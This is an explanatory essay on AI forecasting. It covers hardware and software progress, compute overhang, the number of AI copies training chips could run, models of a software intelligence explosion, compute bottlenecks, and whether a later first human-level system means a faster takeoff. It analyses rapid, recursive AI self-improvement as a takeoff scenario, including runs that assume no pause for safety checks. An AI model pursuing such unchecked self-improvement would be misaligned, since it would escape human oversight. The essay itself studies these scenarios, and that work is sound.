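The supercomputer dates are based on a standard test of high-precision arithmetic, and the chip dates are based on the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. The last column assumes a world stock equal to 40 million H100s, as in the 2026 memo on brain emulation, and about 10^15 operations per second for each H100.

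Even 10^21 operations per second is now within reach. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the combined power of 2 million H100s. Together, these chips can perform about 2 × 10^21 operations per second.

A brain also has to learn, so training runs should be compared with the computation a brain does over many years. At Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, 30 years of thinking takes about 10^24 operations. GPT-4's training, mostly in 2022, took roughly 2 × 10^25, or 20 times as many. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre of 2026. If a site of that class had the equivalent of a million H100s and ran them at a third of their peak speed for 100 days, it would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations. That is 3,000 times Carlsmith's figure for 30 years and 30 times Bostrom's.

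Human-level AI did not appear when computers passed any of these marks, so critics of the hardware argument were right that building a fast enough computer does not also produce the program. But the delay does not yet refute the argument, which was that software would probably follow within two decades of *inexpensive* computers matching the brain. If a single chip counts as inexpensive, those two decades end in 2037 on Moravec's estimate and in 2042 on Carlsmith's. In 2005, hardly anyone used a supercomputer to imitate one person, as Moravec had expected.

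Even a computer with the brain's computing power is too small if the best known program needs 10,000 times as many operations as a brain does. To tell whether hardware or software has held AI back more, we have to measure how fast programs have improved.

### Chess and other early measurements

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003, a program called Deep Junior drew a match with him using about a hundredth of that. Better software therefore halved the compute needed about every 11 months.

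Hardware limited the first run in chess. IBM designed special chips for Deep Blue because ordinary computers were too slow for the programs of the time. If somebody had discovered Deep Junior's methods in 1997, Deep Blue's hardware could have run about 100 such players.

In a 2013 study, Katja Grace looked for the same pattern in six domains, including board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Most of the algorithmic gains came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve, and progress of this kind leaves little surplus compute at the first run.

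*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an especially direct comparison of software and hardware from 2020. Researchers ran 2019 programs for solving logic puzzles on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so twenty years of software had helped about as much as twenty years of hardware. However, progress was very uneven across other kinds of problem, and many algorithms hardly improved.

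### How fast have language models become more efficient?

Ho and colleagues then measured language models themselves, using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. A model with more parameters or more training text makes smaller errors. To represent better software, the researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, and found the yearly rates of increase that best fitted the test results.

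Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (*N*) times the amount of training text (*D*), so gains in the two multiply. If better software doubled the value of each parameter every 24 months and the value of the text every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The actual estimate was about 8 months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14.

That rate, projected over 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while the physical compute in large training runs grew about a millionfold. Greater compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, according to a separate calculation. Hardware and the money to buy it contributed more than software.

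However, nobody observed a 22,000-fold saving in compute directly. That would have required training a 2014 design with an enormous amount of compute until it matched a 2023 model. Ho and colleagues also warned that a new method might save a lot of compute in a large training run but little in a small one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. Most had each saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects, including that of the switch to the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain over an older design called an LSTM, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

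They then trained both designs at several sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. This happens when the new design's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the old design's avoidable error is proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is compute, and the new one's is proportional to *C*^(−*b*), with *b* larger than *a*. The saving is then proportional to

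*C*^(*b*/*a* − 1).

If *b* is 1.25 times *a*, for example, a training run 10,000 times as large increases the saving tenfold, without any further discovery.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, or almost 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In small training runs, all the improvements together gave a gain of less than 100-fold. The main weakness of the estimate is how far it extrapolates, since their largest models had 29 million parameters and leading models have thousands of times as many.

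These results make software progress look less smooth than Grace's did. They put the Transformer's saving at about 77-fold in the training runs of 2017, compared with about 7-fold in Ho and colleagues' estimate. If one idea reduced the compute for running a human-level system 77-fold, developers could run at most 77 systems when the first became possible, because the surplus can't exceed the reduction. That would be a substantial jump, but much smaller than the million copies that a ten-year wait can produce in the 2010 argument.

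### What have the newest measurements found?

Better training text may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared old and new models trained on old and new collections of text. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer one drew on the whole internet and used a trained filter to select text likely to improve a model. At small scale, the data improvements reduced the training compute needed by about 12-fold and the model improvements by 3.7-fold. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that some estimates of software progress could change almost tenfold under different assumptions.

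The cost of *using* AI has fallen faster still. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold per year, six times as fast as the price of compute. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents per question.

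Prices depend on more than software. Companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it, or sell at a loss to attract customers. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold per year when the score was first reached, but at only 4.7-fold per year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall in prices, between 5- and 10-fold per year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3-fold per year to algorithms, close to the 2024 estimate for training.

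Matching an existing model is also easier than building the first one. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, which they can't do for an ability that no model has yet. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate for this catching up, though one commenter thought it was too high. Falling prices are therefore a better guide to how quickly copies would become cheap *after* the first run than to how soon the first run will happen. If prices fell 13-fold per year, a system that cost $1,300 an hour to run would cost $100 an hour one year later.

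Hardware has kept pace. Epoch AI reports that in a year, the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold and its capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Capacity for running agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

### Better software often needs more hardware

It is hard to say whether hardware or software has held AI back, because researchers test most software ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips also slows the search for better programs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a small experiment can make an important idea look unimpressive. Some methods may even do worse than current ones in small training runs but better in large ones, and nobody would discover their value without a large computer.

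Hardware limits also shape which software improvements researchers work on. The original Transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but long texts needed so much memory that the chips were idle most of the time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how researchers used software to get around this limit. A change in 2019 made longer texts practical but lowered the quality of the results, and later changes recovered most of the loss.

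The dependence on scale may matter less from one year to the next. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The older methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the new ones seem to be about 3 times as efficient. If the company had tested the new methods with only the 2025 amount of compute, the gain might have been 2.5-fold. The difference is small because compute only tripled between the two years. It would be much larger over ten years.

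Recent progress at OpenAI shows how hardware and software can each be the main limit at different times. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models could predict held-out code. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025.

The forum user gw suggests a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company could have used more compute. When it solved the problem, it could apply the improvements and the extra compute at once. gw calls this a compute overhang, meaning that much larger training runs were possible, but does not claim to be certain of the explanation. If it is right, this is a small example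 of a software problem that kept available hardware from being used and was then suddenly solved.

OpenAI's models still improved a lot during those two years. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. When one kind of progress stalled, developers put their compute into another, so a large surplus is less likely to sit idle for a decade.

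### The case for a hardware-limited first run

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls growing compute "the key to AI progress" and treats algorithms and data as secondary. Developers' spending is consistent with this view. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If companies keep training their best models on as much compute as they can afford, the first human-level system will probably be one of those models. It would then arrive soon after the necessary hardware, although its developer could still run many copies on the machines that trained it.

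This argument assumes that human-level AI will come from the methods companies are now scaling up. High spending shows that more compute makes those methods work better, but not that every possible method needs that much compute.

### Could a much cheaper method arrive later?

Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI might work like a brain, argued in 2025 that language models will never become fully general and that somebody will eventually discover a different, brain-like method. He expects this method to need about as much compute as one gaming graphics card, even for training.

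Byrnes infers from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, looks much the same throughout and seems to learn nearly everything from scratch. The genome is too small to specify a very complicated design, and evolution had little time between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet humans later invented farming, computers and rockets with the same kind of brain they had on the savannah. He thinks language models lack this simple core, and that enormous amounts of compute and engineering make up for its absence.

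Byrnes also explains why the change would be sudden. Language models became useful early by imitating what people had written. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself, so it would look unimpressive until its design was nearly complete. He expects superintelligence to take no more than about 30 person-years of further research once such a system can do important things that language models can't. Enough chips would already exist to run hundreds of millions of copies. He guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away.

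The compute estimate is the weakest part of Byrnes's argument. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 operations if GPT-4 is the comparison. Spread over 30 years of human learning, that is about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, a fifth of even Moravec's figure. If Bostrom's 10^17 is right, a program that learned as a person does would need more training compute than GPT-4. A simple learning rule could also require a great deal of computation, as other short programs can.

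Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that worse versions of any new method would come before the good one. The first useful version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, and developers would run it on their largest clusters instead of waiting for it to work on a gaming card. They might also combine it with language models. He expects that somebody with a large cluster would have a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on one gaming card.

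Greenblatt notes that language models also have a simple core, which somebody could explain in about 30 pages, but that making them useful took years. Byrnes had compared his brain-like system to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go and quickly became superhuman. Greenblatt answers that the field as a whole took many years to go from weak human to superhuman play at both games. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best players took 30 to 300 times as much compute.

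Byrnes accepts that early versions would work badly, but thinks they would be too bad for anyone to care about. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated whatever others said would probably learn less. Greenblatt's reply seems stronger. Developers can get some benefit from human text without making a brain-like system imitate people constantly, and they have a strong financial reason to look for a combination that works.

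Small hardware can already *run* fairly good models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. But those small models came after the large ones, as Greenblatt would expect. Byrnes's prediction would need a system trained with little compute to do something the largest models cannot.

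Such a result from a small team would be the clearest evidence for Byrnes. A theory of the cortex that worked as a practical learning program would also support him, as would language models that stopped improving at long, open-ended projects even as compute grew. New methods that kept working first on large clusters and only later on small ones would support Greenblatt's view. Byrnes proposed a demanding test for language models, which is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. A language model that passed would refute his claim that they cannot do such things.

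The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 count against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools. They don't rule out a method that needs less compute, and AI might help to find one. The lack of any impressive brain-like system is also weak evidence against such a method, because Byrnes expects it to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds.

Language models could also reach human level first, near the limit of what developers can afford, and Byrnes's method could arrive later. The first run would then be limited by hardware, but a second, much larger jump could follow. If one copy needed a tenth of an H100, the chips that exist at the end of 2026 could run 400 million copies.

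## How fast would AI improve once the first system is running?

Once a human-level system exists, its owner can put copies of it to work on AI research. How fast AI improves depends on how many copies the available chips can run and on what those copies achieve. Training a system takes far more compute than running it, so even if the first system has to wait for sufficient hardware, its owner could run more copies than the 2010 argument assumed.

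### How many copies could the training chips run?

For each token, or piece of a word, that a language model reads or writes, the computer multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds up the results. Running a model therefore takes about two operations per parameter per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations as the prediction.

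Suppose a model has *N* parameters and a developer trains it on *D* tokens. Training takes 6*ND* operations. If the same chips then spend the same length of time running the model, the number of tokens they can process is

6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*.

The number of parameters cancels out because it increases the compute per token by the same proportion in training and in use. If training uses 30 trillion tokens and lasts 100 days, the same chips can then process 90 trillion tokens every 100 days, or about 10 million per second. If each copy works at ten tokens per second, a million copies can run at once.

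Thirty trillion tokens is a realistic amount. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov quotes a Meta announcement that gives a figure of "more than 30 trillion" for its model Llama 4 Behemoth. Another forum user, devrandom (2024), calculated a similar number of copies using a different method in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. Meta trained a smaller Llama model on about 24,000 chips, each able to generate about 2,000 tokens per second. If each copy runs at 40 tokens per second, those chips could run 1.2 million copies.

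These numbers are far higher than the earlier estimate of 1,250 copies of GPT-4, which assumed eight chips per copy. They are higher because one set of chips can hold a single copy of the parameters and use it for many tasks at once. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 recent chips running an open model with a trillion parameters can generate about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for more than 11,000 users at 35 tokens per second each. From here on, a "copy" means one such stream of work.

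The date of the first run affects how many copies of the AI the training chips can run, since they can run more copies when the model is larger. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* points out that if human-level AI comes earlier, from a smaller training run, the training chips can run fewer copies. But a small training run uses a small share of the world's chips, so the developer could buy or rent many more.

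### How much work would a million copies do?

A million copies of an AI would do much less work than a million experts if each copy took far longer than an expert to do the same thinking. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 report for the research group Forethought, suggest that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

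| Tokens needed to match one second of expert work | Experts' worth of work from 10 million tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 |

There is an economic reason to expect the first system to be expensive to run. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, developers can get roughly the same performance with a tenth of the training compute if they use ten times as much compute to run the model. Developers might therefore reach human level with a system that thinks for a long time before they can afford to train one that answers quickly.

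Reinforcement learning both raises and lowers the count. It adds training compute that the calculation above leaves out. If a developer doubles its chips to fit this extra stage into the same 100 days, it can later run twice as many copies. But reinforcement learning often produces models that write out long chains of reasoning, so each task takes more tokens.

The calculation also assumes that chips work as efficiently when they run a model as when they train it. Nesov estimates that even in training, Behemoth's chips ran at only about 20% of their peak speed. When a model writes, its chips often wait for data from memory, and they wait longer when the model has a lot of text to keep track of. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million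 if each contained 128,000. An AI researcher working through a large codebase would be closer to the second case.

After these corrections, the training chips might do the work of anywhere from a thousand to a hundred thousand experts. Even a thousand experts who never slept would be a large addition to one company's research staff. The company could also use the chips that normally serve its customers. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI already had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

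Running many copies could also make the change more gradual. *Before smart AI* calculates that the world could produce at least 23 million tokens per second from any model it could afford to train. Far fewer human AI researchers are thinking at any moment, so AI could contribute more to research than people do even while each token was worth much less than a second of human thought. Research would then speed up before the first run of a human-level system.

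AI may have already started to speed up its own development. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and later about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

### When would progress accelerate?

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the number of chips stays the same. A discovery that halves the compute each copy needs lets twice as many copies run, and they make further discoveries faster. But discoveries become harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

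Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing.

But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Physical limits would slow real software before then.

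The returns parameter, *r*, describes which of these happens. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies.

For software to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But twice as many copies are now doing it, so the doubling takes

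2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last one. When *r* is more than 1, the exponent is negative and progress accelerates. When *r* is less than 1, progress slows.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) if the first takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 135% | 296 days |
| 1 | 100% | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 89% | 121 days |
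| 3 | 63% | 73 days |

Even with an *r* of 0.7, at which progress slows over time, software improves 32-fold in less than a year. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems now improve by roughly that much each year from software, hardware and spending combined.

### What is the evidence on returns?

People can estimate *r* before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If researchers double their total effort while efficiency doubles twice, *r* is 2. Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's estimates, which have central values of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method for planning with limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

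These numbers mostly leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after main training. Eth and Davidson include both and estimate *r* at about 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers got more hardware every year. Some improvements work well only on larger computers, so there could be fewer easy discoveries if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Training also takes time, and if each new generation of models needs months of it, the efficiency of AI software cannot double every few days, however good the research is. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

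### Could the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been, but demographers now expect it to level off.

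Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent so much more on that research.

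The chip example is weaker than it looks. The returns parameter already accounts for discoveries getting harder. Davidson estimated it at about 7 for computing hardware, meaning that each doubling of total research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, though he may have overestimated it. If the number of chip researchers had risen in proportion to the power of chips, as the number of AI researchers could rise with better software, hardware progress would have accelerated.

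Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in ability. Exponential growth in compute has led to roughly linear growth in chess ratings and in the quality of weather forecasts. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat a doubling of software as a doubling of intelligence. Eth and Davidson avoid this by measuring software in extra copies, but they still have to guess how many copies a more capable system is worth.

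Thorstad thinks two well-known arguments for explosive growth are too weak. Chalmers suggested that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines, and cited the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example, from a time when the easiest discoveries in computing had yet to be made. Bostrom suggested that a new AI might improve quickly by reading a great deal. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason to think that such gains would continue until the AI was far more intelligent than humans.

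His objections are convincing against growth that accelerates almost without end, because *r* must eventually fall to zero at the physical limits, but less convincing against a shorter burst that compresses a few years of progress into one.

### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of such a burst in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagined AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They held compute fixed, assumed that nobody would pause the work for safety checks, and ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

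One analysis estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%, respectively. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of extra compute.

Most of this speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, before any further acceleration. In the median case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. A year at that pace would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so this equals four years of overall progress.

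Acceleration adds little at their median *r* of 1.2, which is only just above the threshold. To allow for copies duplicating each other's work and competing for chips, they multiply the exponent by 0.3, so each doubling takes 2^(0.3(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, instead of 2^(1/*r* − 1) times. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before.

The eightfold speed-up is partly a matter of opinion. Five researchers' estimates of how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. Davidson and Houlden used values from 2 to 32 for software.

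The estimate of *r* also depends heavily on its assumptions. It started at 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, which was doubled on the assumption that a more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one. Including improvements made after the main stage of training raised it to 4. Accounting for fixed hardware lowered it to 1.7, and accounting for the discoveries people would make before AI took over lowered it to 1.2. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

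They also had to guess how much room for improvement there is. A person uses about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime, while they assume that training the first AI researcher will take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient, and better data and learning methods might improve it much further. They allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements in total. Three years of progress at the recent pace would use up only three of these.

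### Can more copies make up for less ability?

Many weak researchers may not be able to replace one outstanding researcher. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the usual model of research, enough first-year computer science students would together do better work than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress.

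*Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the research tasks it can already perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost immediately and then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work.

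Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He attributed about half of the growth to better software and the rest to more compute. These estimates give returns on capability of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

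Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimated that it rises about 2.5-fold per year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

He also found that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more uncertainty than all other inputs combined. Dividing different published estimates of that rate by the same growth in staff shows why.

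| Measure of efficiency progress | Gain per year | Returns on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Only improvements that help equally at every scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Algorithms' share of falling prices (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Entire fall in the cost of using AI (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.0 |

The highest number is too high for this purpose, since it includes cheaper hardware and competition between companies. The lowest is probably too low, because a company with many chips could still discover methods that work best at that scale. The values between them are close enough to 1 that small errors could change the answer.

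Tadepalli's model leaves out two things that could matter a great deal. It treats AI that is better than the best human researchers only as more efficient, so it may understate the value of superhuman judgement about what to study. It also does not include the compute that researchers need for experiments.

### Would the copies run out of compute for experiments?

A million AI researchers might have a million good ideas but only enough chips to test a thousand of them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this problem with a standard formula from economics:

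*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI do it. All three equal 1 today. The two factors of ½ give compute and labour equal weight. The number *ρ* describes how well compute and labour can replace each other, and when it is negative, research needs both.

Suppose *ρ* is −0.2, compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. The term *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, which leaves

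*Y* = (½)^(1/−0.2) = (½)^(−5) = 2^5 = 32.

Software can never improve more than 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the company has. Progress approaches this limit slowly as labour increases. A thousand times as much labour makes progress about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast.

| *ρ* | Maximum pace with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
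| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Epoch AI had earlier cited an estimate equivalent to a *ρ* of −0.4 for American manufacturing, and argued that such a value would end an intelligence explosion very early. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. Economists usually measure *ρ* where the ratio of labour to equipment varies about twofold, but an explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or more. Their data also concern increases in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers could become more intelligent and faster as well as more numerous.

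His most important reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute for training a model of a certain quality, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that quality on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size. Software has kept improving anyway, which counts against the objection that only experiments nearly as large as the best models matter.

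Davidson thinks *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0. On that view, a shortage of compute would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can easily replace labour, and vice versa.

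They expressed the answer as an elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and a value below 1 means that progress has a ceiling. They found a value of 2.58 when they counted total research compute, and −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments as large as the company's best models. The theory does not allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

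The evidence therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on which experiments matter. It also consists of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second result, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

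A ceiling would rule out endless acceleration, unless discoveries became easier to find as software improved. Takeoff could still be fast, since software progress at ten times today's pace would produce ten years' worth in one year.

### What would a later first run change?

The maximum pace depends on how much compute the company has at the start. If *K* is not 1, the same calculation gives a maximum of 32*K*, so a company that starts with twice as much compute can go twice as fast before a shortage of experiments stops it from speeding up further.

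Suppose the first run happens in 2030 with one unit of research compute. If compute doubles every two years, a first run in 2040 would have 32 units (*K* = 32), and the ceiling would rise from 32 to 1,024 times today's pace. There would also be more copies from the start. This supports Shulman and Sandberg's claim that a later first run leads to a faster takeoff.

But the extra compute helps less if experiments have to be as large as the best models. If training runs had also grown 32-fold by 2040, the company could run no more full-size experiments than in 2030. It would have an advantage only if the human-level system needed a small share of its chips to train. In the extreme case, if Byrnes's brain-like method could train the system on one gaming graphics card, a company with a million chips could run hundreds of thousands of full-size experiments at once.

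A later first run could also leave fewer improvements to find. Eth and Davidson note that an early first run is more likely to happen while *r* is still above 1. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, *r* falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement in software, and people make one such improvement about every two years. Ten more years of human research would therefore lower *r* from 1.2 to about 0.35. The takeoff would begin with more chips and more copies of the AI, but it would slow sooner.

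This applies only if software keeps improving during the wait. If researchers spend those ten years stuck for lack of one idea, the improvements that build on it will still be undiscovered when somebody has it, and the company will have ten more years' worth of chips to search for them with.

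## Does a later arrival date predict a faster or a slower takeoff?

Forecasters disagree about how the date of human-level AI affects the speed of takeoff, and the answer depends on why AI is late. Shulman and Sandberg expected a late first run to make takeoff faster, because compute accumulates while researchers look for the right program. Others expect a late first run to make takeoff slower, because whatever makes human-level AI hard to reach will probably make it hard to improve as well.

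### The case that later means faster

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a version of the 2010 argument to explain the company's strategy. He wrote that many people there thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. He expected an early arrival to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely because less spare compute would have built up. He thought a slow takeoff would give people more time to learn from real systems how to make AI safe.

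Two researchers outside OpenAI, Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz, then tried to write the strongest version of this case, though neither fully accepted it. They agreed that a late arrival followed by a slow takeoff would be best, because people would have more time before and during takeoff. But they thought a slow takeoff might become less likely the longer the wait. The supply of compute could jump if someone invented a better kind of chip, investors suddenly provided much more money, or a government lifted a ban on large training runs.

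A later arrival could also make coordination harder. In 2023, a handful of Western companies led the field, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous. They needed so much compute that everyone could see who was building the largest models. If these companies agreed to go slowly during takeoff, they might manage to do so. By 2033, there could be more companies, including some in China and some that are less cautious.

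The case also assumes that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers could then study very capable systems and governments could respond to abilities they had already seen. If moving faster now brings human-level AI a year earlier and makes takeoff six months longer, it is worthwhile only when a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

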